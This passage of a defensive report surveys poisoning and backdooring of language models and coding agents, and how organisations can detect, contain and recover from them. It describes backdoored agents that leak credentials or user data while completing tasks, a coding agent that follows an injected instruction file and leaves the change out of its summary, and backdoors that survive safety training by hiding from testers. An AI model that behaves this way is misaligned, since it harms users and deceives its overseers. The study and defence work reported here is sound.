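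On 941 bug-fixing tasks, all five models added the line to every fix for the chosen project and to none of the others. They also fixed the bug correctly every time, so a reviewer who checked only whether the bug was gone would have approved the change. Mada used 463 of the tasks to check that the backdoor worked on unfamiliar code, but these came from just four files, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it would be if the code were more varied. The added line was easy to recognise as unnecessary, and the experiment does not show whether the models could insert a real vulnerability that a careful reviewer would miss. Mada works for AISLE, a company that sells protection against such attacks.

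Katie Paxton-Fear's experiment received more attention. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and is a security advocate for Semgrep, a code-security company (TechNews, *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人*, 2026). *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for under $100.

Reports describe the result differently. SecurityLab's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) presents it as a way to put vulnerabilities into AI-written code. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats*, an automated summary of coverage by The Register, says that the backdoor took ten training examples and enabled remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Both descriptions would be accurate if the model wrote code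 with a flaw that allowed this. The experiment would then be an example of insecure code rather than of an agent acting without permission.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 750 that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for a reliable credential-stealing agent, perhaps because the behaviour was simpler or the standard of success was looser. The low cost is more certain, and it fits Mada's figure. But these experiments do not show that real attacks have happened. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published days before the news coverage, says there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

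### Commands that the user did not request

An agent can also take an action that has nothing to do with its task. Hu and colleagues demonstrated the first step, in which the agent writes the attacker's command. *Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) in Microsoft's security research and AI red teams, reports the same kind of outcome for coding agents attacked after pretraining. It describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can trigger remote code execution. A company could therefore be exposed by training on someone else's data or by starting from someone else's weights.

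A separate Microsoft project, Lazarus, changes a model's weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker could add a backdoor to a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the units that make up a neural network. According to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the method requires no retraining, and the agent executes the attacker's command when the trigger appears. The attacker must be able to alter the model file, as a supplier or an intruder in the company's model storage could. Microsoft also found that leading AI agents can identify the unusual edits.

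### Disclosure of private data

A poisoned coding agent can breach confidentiality by sending private data to an attacker. Pallakonda and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that leaked credentials. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by slabb, describes a similar test in which the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50. Inside a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a particular phrase triggered it to steal credentials.

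*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of planting such a backdoor. It tested agents that handled customer service for a shop or an airline (in the τ-Bench benchmark) and agents that browsed websites (in the WebArena benchmark), rather than coding agents. Both kinds learned to send the user's details or the purpose of the task to an outside server when a trigger appeared, and then to carry on working.

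In the simplest attack, the attacker supplies poisoned fine-tuning examples. Each example is a trace, a record of what an agent saw and did at each step of a task. The attacker can instead publish a poisoned base model, which a customer then fine-tunes on clean data.

The third attack is specific to agents. Developers often record traces of a strong "teacher" model working on websites or with software tools, then train a cheaper model to imitate it. An attacker who controls one of those websites or tools can hide an instruction there. If the teacher follows it, the developer records the malicious action as an example of good work, so the attacker can poison the training data without direct access to the dataset.

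| Where the poison enters | Agent | Poisoned share of training data | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Shop | 2.5% (100 examples) | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning data | Web | 1% (454 examples) | 99.1% |
| Base model | Airline | 50% in the supplier's data, none in the customer's | Over 90% |
| Base model | Web | 25% in the supplier's data, none in the customer's | 100% |
| Website or tool used to collect data | Shop | 5% (200 examples) | 100% |
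| Website or tool used to collect data | Web | 2.3% (1,242 examples) | 91.7% |

The backdoor's success rate rose abruptly as the number of poisoned examples increased. In the shop, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a success rate of 1%, and 100 produced a rate of 97%. Larger models were no safer. With 5% of the data poisoned, the attack worked 47% of the time on a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

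The results for poisoned base models look more alarming than those in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, where clean fine-tuning removed most of a backdoor's effect. One possible reason is that Boisvert and colleagues used very heavily poisoned base models. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, but they expect reinforcement learning to leave the backdoor in place because a poisoned agent still completes its tasks and earns its reward.

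The agents' performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal the poisoning. After fine-tuning on data from the compromised tool, the shop agent completed 43.8% of its tasks, up from 22.6% before fine-tuning, and the web agent completed 16.3%, up from 0.6%. The training was therefore useful despite the poison. When the attacker supplied poisoned examples directly, the agents did about as well as ones trained on clean data. However, few companies would deploy an agent that completes only 16% of its tasks.

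### Why the defences in *Malice in Agentland* struggled

The researchers first tested whether four guardrail models, which screen text for harmful content, could find the poisoned examples before training. When the attacker had supplied the examples directly, the best detection rate was 7.8%. That guardrail also flagged 51.8% of the clean shop data, because customer-service conversations contain many addresses and card numbers.

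One guardrail did much better on traces from compromised websites, detecting 69.3% of the poisoned ones with no false alarms. Boisvert and colleagues argue that the roughly 370 poisoned traces it missed would still be enough to compromise the model. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on the filtered data. In their other web experiment, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned examples that had any effect, and 454 were enough for near-certain success.

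They also tested a method that looks for unusual activity associated with the weights changed by fine-tuning. It caught every attack but raised false alarms on 97% of ordinary airline tasks and 100% of ordinary web tasks. The method had to learn what normal activity looked like from other data, which did not resemble these tasks closely enough.

General-purpose models had mixed results when used to judge each action. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action by the web agent and raised no false alarms, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of ordinary cases. The full-size GPT-5 caught only 29% of the web agent's malicious actions. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones might do better, but the gap between the two settings suggests that success in one kind of work is a poor predictor of success in another.

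Boisvert and colleagues blame the lack of context for the difficulty of detecting these leaks. Sending data to an outside service is often part of an agent's job, and only the user's request and the earlier steps show whether it is appropriate. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, by Boisvert, Puri and Drouin, gives the example of a product manager who asks an agent to write a strategy memo using confidential financial figures. While researching a competitor, the agent visits a page containing the trigger, sends the whole request to the attacker, and then delivers a satisfactory memo. Without information that the figures are confidential, a monitor can't distinguish the upload from any other call to an outside service.

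### Poisoned weights and instructions read during use

An unpoisoned agent can do the same damage through indirect prompt injection, in which it follows malicious instructions in something it reads. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test of this on OpenAI's coding agent Codex. A malicious software package wrote an instruction file into the project, and Codex followed it, adding a delay to the program and leaving the change out of its summary.

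The two attacks need different fixes. In NVIDIA's example, deleting the instruction file removes the cause, and the same model is safe to use on another project. A poisoned model keeps its backdoor in every project, so its owner has to replace the weights. The backdoor's trigger may also be harmless text that contains no instruction, because the model learned the action during training.

A malicious entry in an agent's stored memory falls between the two. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, points out that such an entry can also lie dormant until a particular moment. The entry lasts from one session to the next, but an administrator can delete it without changing the model.

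In *Malice in Agentland*, compromised websites and tools turn prompt injection into model poisoning. The teacher model obeys an instruction planted in them, and the student model learns the behaviour through fine-tuning. However, the researchers showed the student the same instruction again during testing, so part of the effect was ordinary prompt injection. The instruction worked on 17% of customer-service tasks and 41% of web tasks before fine-tuning, and the poisoning raised those rates to 100% and 92%.

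### Limiting what an agent can do

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that backdoors survive standard testing. Developers can still limit the damage without knowing whether a model is poisoned. For example, if the agent's account lacks permission to read a file, the operating system blocks the request regardless of why the model made it.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* observes that an analyst who finds a conventional backdoor can point to the suspicious code and work out what it could reach. Nobody can reliably do this by reading a model's weights, but an administrator can read an agent's permissions, which are ordinary settings, to see what the agent could reach.

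*Malice in Agentland* illustrates how much permissions matter. The researchers let their web agent call outside services because they considered this natural for such an agent. Without that permission, the surrounding software would have rejected the malicious request as invalid. The researchers did not test tighter permissions as a defence, so the case for the controls below rests on how the attacks work rather than on measured results.

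| Control | Damage it can contain | Damage it leaves possible | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Use of files and credentials outside the task | Misuse of whatever the task needs | Work stops when the agent lacks access it needs |
| Isolation from the rest of the machine | Theft or damage outside the isolated area | Harm to the files inside it, and flaws in the finished code | Slower set-up, and some tools may be missing |
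| Restricted network access | Uploads to, and downloads from, unapproved addresses | Local damage, and misuse of approved services | The agent may be unable to install packages or read documentation |
| Human approval | Actions that a reviewer recognises as wrong | Actions that look routine | Interruptions, and less work done unattended |

A developer can limit an agent's permissions by giving it a separate account with access to only one project and no credentials for publishing software or changing live systems. LiteLLM instead gave its agents the owner's token. Microsoft also recommends strong identity and auditing controls for agents. A separate identity helps investigators tell an agent's actions from its user's, and the company can cancel the agent's access without locking anyone else out.

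Isolation means running the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the project and little else. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* describes two such products, both then in early preview, one that isolates agents on a computer and another that runs them in the cloud. Forte Group's *When Nothing in the Repository Appears Malicious* warns that isolating every session and restricting its network access slows delivery, and that a team of five will weigh this differently from an organisation with 500 engineers.

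A list of approved addresses would probably have blocked the uploads in *Malice in Agentland* and the download in Hu and colleagues' attack, since an attacker's server would not normally be on it. But Boisvert and colleagues point out that a backdoor could instead make an agent delete data, change permissions or email confidential material through an approved service. Companies therefore need to limit both which addresses an agent can reach and what it can do inside the company.

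These restrictions have drawbacks, as the strategy memo example shows. The company could prevent that leak by having one agent search the web without access to the financial figures and another write the memo without web access. But the research would then be less tailored to the company's position, and someone would have to check what passed between the two agents.

Human approval is useful for a few consequential actions, such as sending data outside the company or publishing a release. If people must approve every command, they may start approving them without reading. The request should show the exact command and where any data will go, using information from the surrounding software. The agent's own description is not reliable enough, since Pallakonda and colleagues' agent and the agent in NVIDIA's test both mentioned only their legitimate work.

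None of these restrictions stops a poisoned agent from writing insecure code, because the developer takes the finished code out of the isolated area and uses it. Someone has to review the whole change, including lines unrelated to the request. In Mada's experiment, a reviewer who asked why each new line was there would have found the backdoor's effect, even without suspecting the model. This review takes time, which reduces the main benefit of having an agent write the code.

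## Checking whether a model was altered after a breach

After an intrusion, a company has to decide whether to keep using its model, however tightly it limits what the model can do. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open-weight model on its customers' support requests. It keeps the training records and saved weights in a data store, and a model registry lists the version approved for use. Investigators find that an intruder could write to both the data store and the registry from 10 to 12 June. The company had been using a model approved in May. On 11 June, a scheduled job trained a new model, and on 12 June the build pipeline signed and released it.

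The company can find out almost for certain whether the May model has changed, using methods that work on any file. The June model is much harder to check, because the intruder could have altered the data before training began.

### Logs

The data store's logs should list each file write, with its time and account. Investigators can set aside the writes made by known jobs and review the rest. An intruder using a stolen credential appears under an employee's name, so investigators also need to ask employees which changes were theirs. Some cloud services record access to individual files only if the customer turns this on. If it was off, a lack of suspicious entries is very weak evidence that the files weren't altered.

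An intruder may also have edited any logs kept in the same data store. Banerjee and Aarne include tamper-proof logging among the basic protections for AI infrastructure. One way to do this is to send each log entry immediately to a separate system, where the account that caused the entry cannot change or delete it.

The three-day estimate is only as reliable as these logs. LiteLLM's master key was exposed for more than four months before an attacker used it. If the company knows when its own credential leaked, it should treat that date as the start of the breach rather than the date of the first suspicious log entry.

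Logs are the only check that helps much with confidentiality. Copying a file doesn't change it, so no later test of the file can reveal the theft. If the logs don't record file reads, the company should assume the intruder has the customer records, the weights and any passwords stored with them.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Simpler checksums are designed to catch copying errors and do not protect against deliberate changes in this way.

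The company can hash the May model's file and compare the result with the hash it recorded in May. If the hashes match, the file is the one it approved. The intruder could still have swapped in another model for a day and then put the original back. To check for that, the company needs a record of which file its servers loaded each day.

The recorded hash also has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't reach, such as an offline backup. If it was in the registry, someone who replaced the model could have replaced the hash too.

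A digital signature deals with this problem. The signer keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. To sign a model, the signing system computes the file's hash and uses the private key to produce a signature for that hash. Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the public key to check the signature. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone signed it with a different private key. An intruder who replaced the May model could not validly sign the replacement without access to the company's private key or signing system. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they did not name the algorithms, so the public does not know whether the weaknesses affect signature schemes.

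The June model also has a valid signature, but the company can conclude much less from it. Suppose the intruder added 200 poisoned records on 10 June, the training job read them on 11 June, and the pipeline signed the resulting model on 12 June. The signature is valid because the file has not changed since then. It proves that the company's signing system approved this exact file, but not that the training data was clean.

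A valid signature cannot rule out a compromised signing pipeline. An attacker who controls the pipeline can make it sign a malicious file, as happened with LiteLLM 1.107.0. The signature should cover both the weights and the code around them.

### Provenance records

A provenance record of the June model's training would list the hash of every data file that the training job read, the versions of the base model and code, the settings, and the hash of the finished weights. The company could compare these with a backup from before 10 June. If everything matched, the model would have been trained only on data that the intruder had not changed.

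Some files will probably differ, because new support requests arrive every day. The company must then explain each added or edited record. A few dozen poisoned examples can be enough to plant a backdoor during fine-tuning, so 50 unexplained records could be enough to do harm. Discarding the June model would probably be cheaper than proving that all 50 were harmless.

Even with a complete match, the model could have been poisoned in two ways. A customer could have submitted poisoned requests through the normal support form, so that the data was bad before the company recorded it. Or the intruder could have controlled the training machine as well as the data store, and made the machine record one dataset while training on another.

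Repeating the training run and comparing hashes usually won't show whether the model was altered. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Two untampered runs on the same data can therefore produce slightly different weights, which have completely different hashes.

### Behavioural tests

Without a provenance record, the company has to examine the June model itself. It can start by giving the May and June models the same tasks. A large drop in performance would suggest sabotage, but a normal score would not rule out a backdoor, as with Pallakonda and colleagues' agent.

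Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, studied a defender in a similar position, who has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some had become easier to jailbreak even without the trigger, and some scored very differently on a test of truthfulness. The company can test for both and, unlike the defender in the study, can compare the results with the May model's. A big difference would be a good reason to withdraw the June model. A normal result would not show that it is safe, because none of the methods tested in *ToxScreen* reliably exposed every backdoor.

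Their most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers on about 150 prompts each and ranked them by how often the bad behaviour appeared. It identified the real trigger whenever the backdoor worked. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, and they inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training. A company wouldn't know the trigger or its position. The search also takes about 3.6 million test prompts per model. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger without a list all failed to recover it and found general jailbreaks instead.

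### TrojAI's tests of backdoor detectors

TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested for several years whether detectors could tell poisoned models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues describe the results in the programme's final report, dated January 2026. In each round, evaluators prepared clean and poisoned models and gave research teams some of them to develop detectors with. They then used a NIST server to run the detectors on models the teams had not seen.

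The main score, called AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

The teams used two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when there are similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach. These are some of the scores they report for it:

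| What the models did | Highest AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classified images (four rounds, 2020–21) | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| Judged whether text was positive or negative (two rounds, 2021) | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Answered questions about a text (2021) | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Detected Android malware (2023) | 0.99 | One score reported |
| Detected malicious network traffic (2024) | 0.71 | One score reported |
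| Generated text (large language models, 2024) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BAIT, a method from Purdue University's team, achieved one of the two perfect scores on language models. It searches for the attacker's chosen reply rather than the trigger. If a model has learned a fixed reply, each word of it strongly predicts the next. BAIT therefore tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first word and checks whether an unusually predictable sentence follows across many unrelated prompts. This would not work for a backdoor whose output varies, such as one that inserts different flaws into different programs.

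The perfect scores also came from a favourable test. The models were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the evaluators included a poisoned model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. The four best detectors all scored 1.00 in that test, but when the evaluators later tried them on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

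When the evaluators swapped detectors among three rounds of image classifiers, most of the successful ones also did much worse on the other rounds' models, though one team's later detectors did better. Moving from images to text took substantial extra work, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion parameters among the areas needing further study.

Some clean models triggered false alarms. A model can accidentally learn a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, that a detector flags as a backdoor. A company investigating a breach may therefore get a positive result because of a flaw unrelated to the intruder.

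TrojAI also tested ways of removing backdoors. On image classifiers, one method reduced the attack's success rate to 7% while keeping 96% accuracy on clean pictures. Backdoors were harder to remove from language models. On a late-2024 leaderboard, the top-ranked method left backdoors working about 66% of the time. Another method reduced this to about 41%, but the models' average MMLU score fell to 25%, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem.

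### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner from Microsoft that looks for triggers in language models. It needs the model's files, but no training data or prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the same memorisation that lets attackers extract training data. Poisoned models often memorise their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones, so the scanner collects 510 samples of text from the model and looks for recurring strings. It then tests pieces of these strings as possible triggers.

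The scanner ranks the candidates using three signals:

- **Attention.** This is the mechanism that controls how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens mostly influence one another and have little influence on the rest of the prompt.
- **Predictability.** The trigger narrows the range of likely replies, especially if the attacker chose a fixed one.
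- **Change from normal.** The reply that the model would usually give becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

A check for a backdoor often doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

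The team tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 (88%) of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of raising none.

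Microsoft's scanner also did better than BAIT, which detected 43% to 92% of backdoors in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours. The Microsoft team ran this comparison itself, and BAIT's percentages do not match whole numbers of the models listed, so they are best treated as approximate.

The final step still requires some idea of what the backdoor does. The researchers measured whether replies became similar to one another in the first group, and counted security flaws in the second. If the company in the example worried that its model might leak customers' details, it would need a way to measure that, and the paper does not test one.

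Microsoft describes the scanner as one layer of defence. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, cannot examine a model available only through a supplier's interface, and has not been tested on models that also handle images. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could make the trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

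Some backdoors respond to a subject or type of task, so a scanner has no trigger phrase to recover. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested a publicly released trigger scanner on 18 models that gave biased answers whenever they performed a particular task. The scanner flagged none of them, and their median suspicion score was lower than the clean models'. But the text it collected from each of the 18 contained fragments of the biased content, so a person reading that text might have noticed something wrong.

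*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether text sampled from a poisoned model reveals the poisoning. The model's backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional series, but only one of 512 samples was related to this. The result casts doubt on the approach for this kind of backdoor, but it does not test Microsoft's full scanner because the researchers used a simpler sampling method.

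Examining the model's internal activity hasn't solved the problem either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use it to work out a trigger's meaning when they already knew the bad behaviour. They succeeded with simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic cases. A secret loyalty could be even harder to find because it may have no specific trigger.

### Further training as a remedy

More safety training might not remove a backdoor from the company's June model. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models that wrote insecure code or hostile messages when a trigger appeared. As Reese and colleagues summarise the work, the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model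 to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers. The behaviour persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

This showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In later experiments, some backdoors survived almost unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect of others. A company that doesn't know what the intruder planted can't tell which result to expect.

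Researchers have since found better ways to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews work on probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In models built for the experiments, probes detected imminent bad behaviour with an AUC above 0.99, in some cases without examples of the trigger. The review warns that probes may fail on other types of model, or if an attacker trains the backdoor to evade them. It also reports that a newer form of adversarial training, which works on the model's internal activity, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger.

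TrojAI's evaluators got an average AUC of 0.998 with probes when the poisoned examples placed the attacker's reply directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later. The probes also needed examples containing the trigger, which the company would not have.

Detecting a trigger's effect does not necessarily show how to remove it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when triggered. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped the switch, but the researchers knew the trigger and could check whether each change worked.

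### Restoring, retraining or scanning

| Option | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the May model | Copying a file, and losing the June model's improvements | Very high that the intruder's changes to the weights are gone, if the copy and its hash predate the breach |
| Retrain on restored data | Another fine-tuning run, or far more if the company has to repeat pretraining | High, if the data, code, starting weights and training machines are all clean |
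| Scan the June model and keep it | Usually much less than pretraining, though BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on some models | A working trigger is strong evidence of a backdoor, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety |

The value of a clean scan depends on the kind of backdoor. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the intruder planted one. For a fixed-reply backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests, a clean result from a scanner that detects 88% of them lowers the chance to about 1.3%. For a backdoor that responds to a type of task, the chance remains 10% if the scanner misses all such backdoors, as it did in *Localize-and-Detect*.

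In this case the company should withdraw the June model, save a copy for investigators, and restore the May model. If it needs what the June model learned, it can restore the data from before the breach, add only the new records it can verify, and retrain. Fine-tuning is cheap enough that retraining makes more sense than trying to prove the June model clean. Before retraining, the company should replace the stolen credentials and rebuild any machine the intruder may have controlled, or the new model could be compromised in the same way.

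A company has to retrain its model if it has no trustworthy copy, for example because the breach began before training. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can download the base model again and check its hash against the publisher's. A developer that trains its own base model can resume from the last checkpoint saved before the breach, but has to repeat all the training since then. That means repeating only days of work if it discovers the intrusion within days, but could be enormously expensive if discovery takes months, in which case scanning becomes more useful for deciding what to investigate first.

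The company also has to trace what the June model produced. Other models may have been trained on its answers, and employees may have used code that it wrote. In Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario, a developer discovers after nine months that its coding agent was poisoned. Replacing the model is relatively easy, but government and industry end up rewriting years of software because they can no longer tell which code is safe.

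## Which existing attack techniques carry over most readily

Recovery can be so expensive that a company needs to know which attacks to prevent first. Stealing credentials and corrupting software packages are the conventional techniques that need the least change to work against AI systems. There is much less evidence that either can be used to change what a model does.

### Four criteria and two questions

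This section compares attack techniques by the access an attacker needs beforehand, how much the attacker must know about machine learning, how reliably the technique produces the intended result, and whether the evidence comes from real incidents or only experiments.

A technique that reliably gets an attacker into an AI system may not reliably let them make a lasting, useful change to a model. An attacker with a stolen cloud key may get in within minutes. To change the model, they also need write access to data or weights that the company will go on to use. The change must then produce the intended behaviour and survive later training and testing, and the attacker needs some way to benefit from it.

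Incident reports are better evidence about break-ins than about poisoning. A stolen key can lead to an unexpected bill, and malware leaves files to examine, but a backdoor may go unnoticed for as long as the model is in use. *Data poisoning*, a guide from the security company Vectra AI, reports that none of the analyst reports or surveys it drew on gave a figure for how often data poisoning happens. The shortage of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

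### Six techniques compared

| Technique | Access needed first | Machine-learning knowledge | Getting into AI systems | Making a lasting, useful change to a model | Real incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | A leaked, phished or stolen credential | None to get in | Easy, within the credential's permissions | Uncertain: IBM's testers replaced model files, but not with poisoned models | Many thefts, no known poisoning |
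| Dependency compromise | Control of a package or its build pipeline | None to get in | Easy, on every machine that installs the package | Uncertain: the LiteLLM malware stole credentials | Several, no known poisoning |
| Domain takeover | Money for a lapsed domain | Some, to design the poison | No entry, only control of what the domain serves | Worked on 60% to 90% of targets in small tests on a research model | None found |
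| Insider access | A job with the right permissions | Often part of the job | Already inside | Plausible, but no known case of a planted backdoor | ByteDance, where an intern disrupted training |
| Malicious files | A victim who loads the file | None to run code | Easy once the victim loads the file | The hidden code need not change the weights, though the file can also hold a poisoned model | Over 100 malicious uploads found, number of victims unknown |
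| Memory faults | A program on the same machine, and vulnerable memory | Considerable for a backdoor, little for sabotage | Hard, because the attacker needs a program there already | Precise in experiments, but reloading the model usually removes the change | None known |

Among techniques for gaining access, credential theft and dependency compromise carry over most readily. The methods used against LiteLLM would have worked against any popular package and required no understanding of models. AI mainly made what the attackers stole more valuable. A malicious package reaches more victims than a single stolen password, but the attacker can't choose what permissions those victims have.

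Some attackers may not need a credential. Trend Micro, a security company, found more than 8,000 container registries (stores of ready-to-run software) exposed to the internet, 70% of which let outsiders write to them. It also counted 1,453 AI models that an attacker could have exploited. The company says the case study it submitted to MITRE was based on a real-world data-poisoning attack, but these figures measure how many models were exposed, not how many were altered.

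The ranking changes when techniques are judged by whether they let an attacker alter a model. Buying a lapsed domain doesn't give the attacker access to a company's systems, but it has better experimental support than credential theft because Carlini and colleagues trained a model on the replaced pictures and measured the effect. Memory faults can also change a model very precisely, but the attacker must first get a program onto the right machine. An insider is probably best placed, having both access and knowledge, although the one well-documented case involved disruption rather than a backdoor.

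In the LiteLLM incidents, the attackers chose software used with AI, but they wanted credentials, as they might have from any other target. The incidents don't fit the shift Smith and Ingram described in 2025, from conventional goals, such as gaining higher privileges, to manipulating what AI systems produce.

### How MITRE ATLAS connects conventional attacks to AI

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue called ATT&CK of the methods intruders use in real attacks. ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI. Both catalogues distinguish an attacker's goals at each stage (tactics) from the methods for achieving them (techniques). Cunningham and Dotter (2026) explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that conventional security models remain essential but miss some routes into AI systems.

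Fourteen of the 16 tactics in the July release of MITRE ATLAS (2026) link to an equivalent in ATT&CK, including initial access, credential access and exfiltration (getting stolen data out). MITRE added credential access to ATLAS only in October 2023, and lateral movement (moving from one system to another) in October 2025. ATLAS lists model registries, notebooks and training pipelines as possible destinations for lateral movement, similar to the systems that IBM's testers moved through.

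The remaining two tactics have no equivalent in ATT&CK. AI model access ranges from sending a model questions to knowing its internal workings in full. AI attack staging covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on or poisoning the target model. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a training company's glossary entry, describes these as the two areas where a conventional threat model "has nothing useful to say". That overstates the difference for model access, which often depends on an ordinary account's permissions, but it is closer to the truth for staging, because skills in breaking into systems don't help much in designing poisoned data that a model will learn from.

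Persistence changes in meaning more than any other tactic. In a conventional attack, it means keeping access after the victim restarts a machine or changes a password, for example by installing a hidden program. MITRE's version for AI includes leaving poisoned training data or an altered model. A company could therefore replace every stolen credential, remove all the malware, and still be running a model the attacker has poisoned.

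ATLAS also describes how a conventional attack can lead to poisoning. According to the definition reproduced in *Valid Accounts*, from MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences, a stolen credential may let its holder write to the data or models a company uses. D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* describes poisoning through a supply-chain compromise or through tampering after the attacker has gained access. D3FEND's *Poison AI Model* includes editing the weights directly and interfering with training.

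MITRE also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

The grades here come from independent sites that republish the ATLAS data, and their copies may be out of date. insidejob's *Valid Accounts* lists the use of stolen accounts as "realized". PromptRiskDB lists poisoning training data as "realized" too, but poisoning a model as only "demonstrated". Its *Publish Poisoned Datasets* also lists releasing a poisoned dataset as "demonstrated".

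Stolen accounts and poisoned data are both graded as realized, but a technique needs only one real incident to qualify, even if the attack was neither lasting nor profitable. The grade is evidence that an attack is not purely theoretical, but we can't use it to tell which of two realized techniques is more common or works better.

### What RAND's report covers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, addresses the theft of weights. Banerjee and Aarne say it provides a threat model and a defensive framework, though its implementation remains incomplete. They know of no equivalent for integrity that maps the threats, defines levels of security and gives concrete guidance. They recommend that NIST fill part of this gap with voluntary security frameworks covering all of a model's development.

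Many protections against stealing a model also make it harder to alter. If fewer accounts can reach the weights, an intruder has fewer accounts to take over for either purpose. But some protections work only against theft. Weights are usually very large files, so a company can slow a thief by limiting how much data leaves its network, but that limit doesn't stop an intruder from adding a few hundred records to a fine-tuning dataset. Encrypting stored weights protects them if someone steals a copy, but doesn't show whether the training data was clean. A company could prevent theft well and still be unable to prove that the model in use is the one it approved.

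A company that publishes its model weights does not need to keep them secret, but it still has to stop attackers from replacing them.

### A French assessment of how easy poisoning is

Two French industry groups reached a different view of poisoning in Campus Cyber and Hub France IA's *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026). They rate how easy an attack is by averaging five scores, each from 1 (hard) to 3 (easy). The scores cover the time, resources, expertise, knowledge of the target and access that the attacker needs. For poisoned training data, the calculation is:

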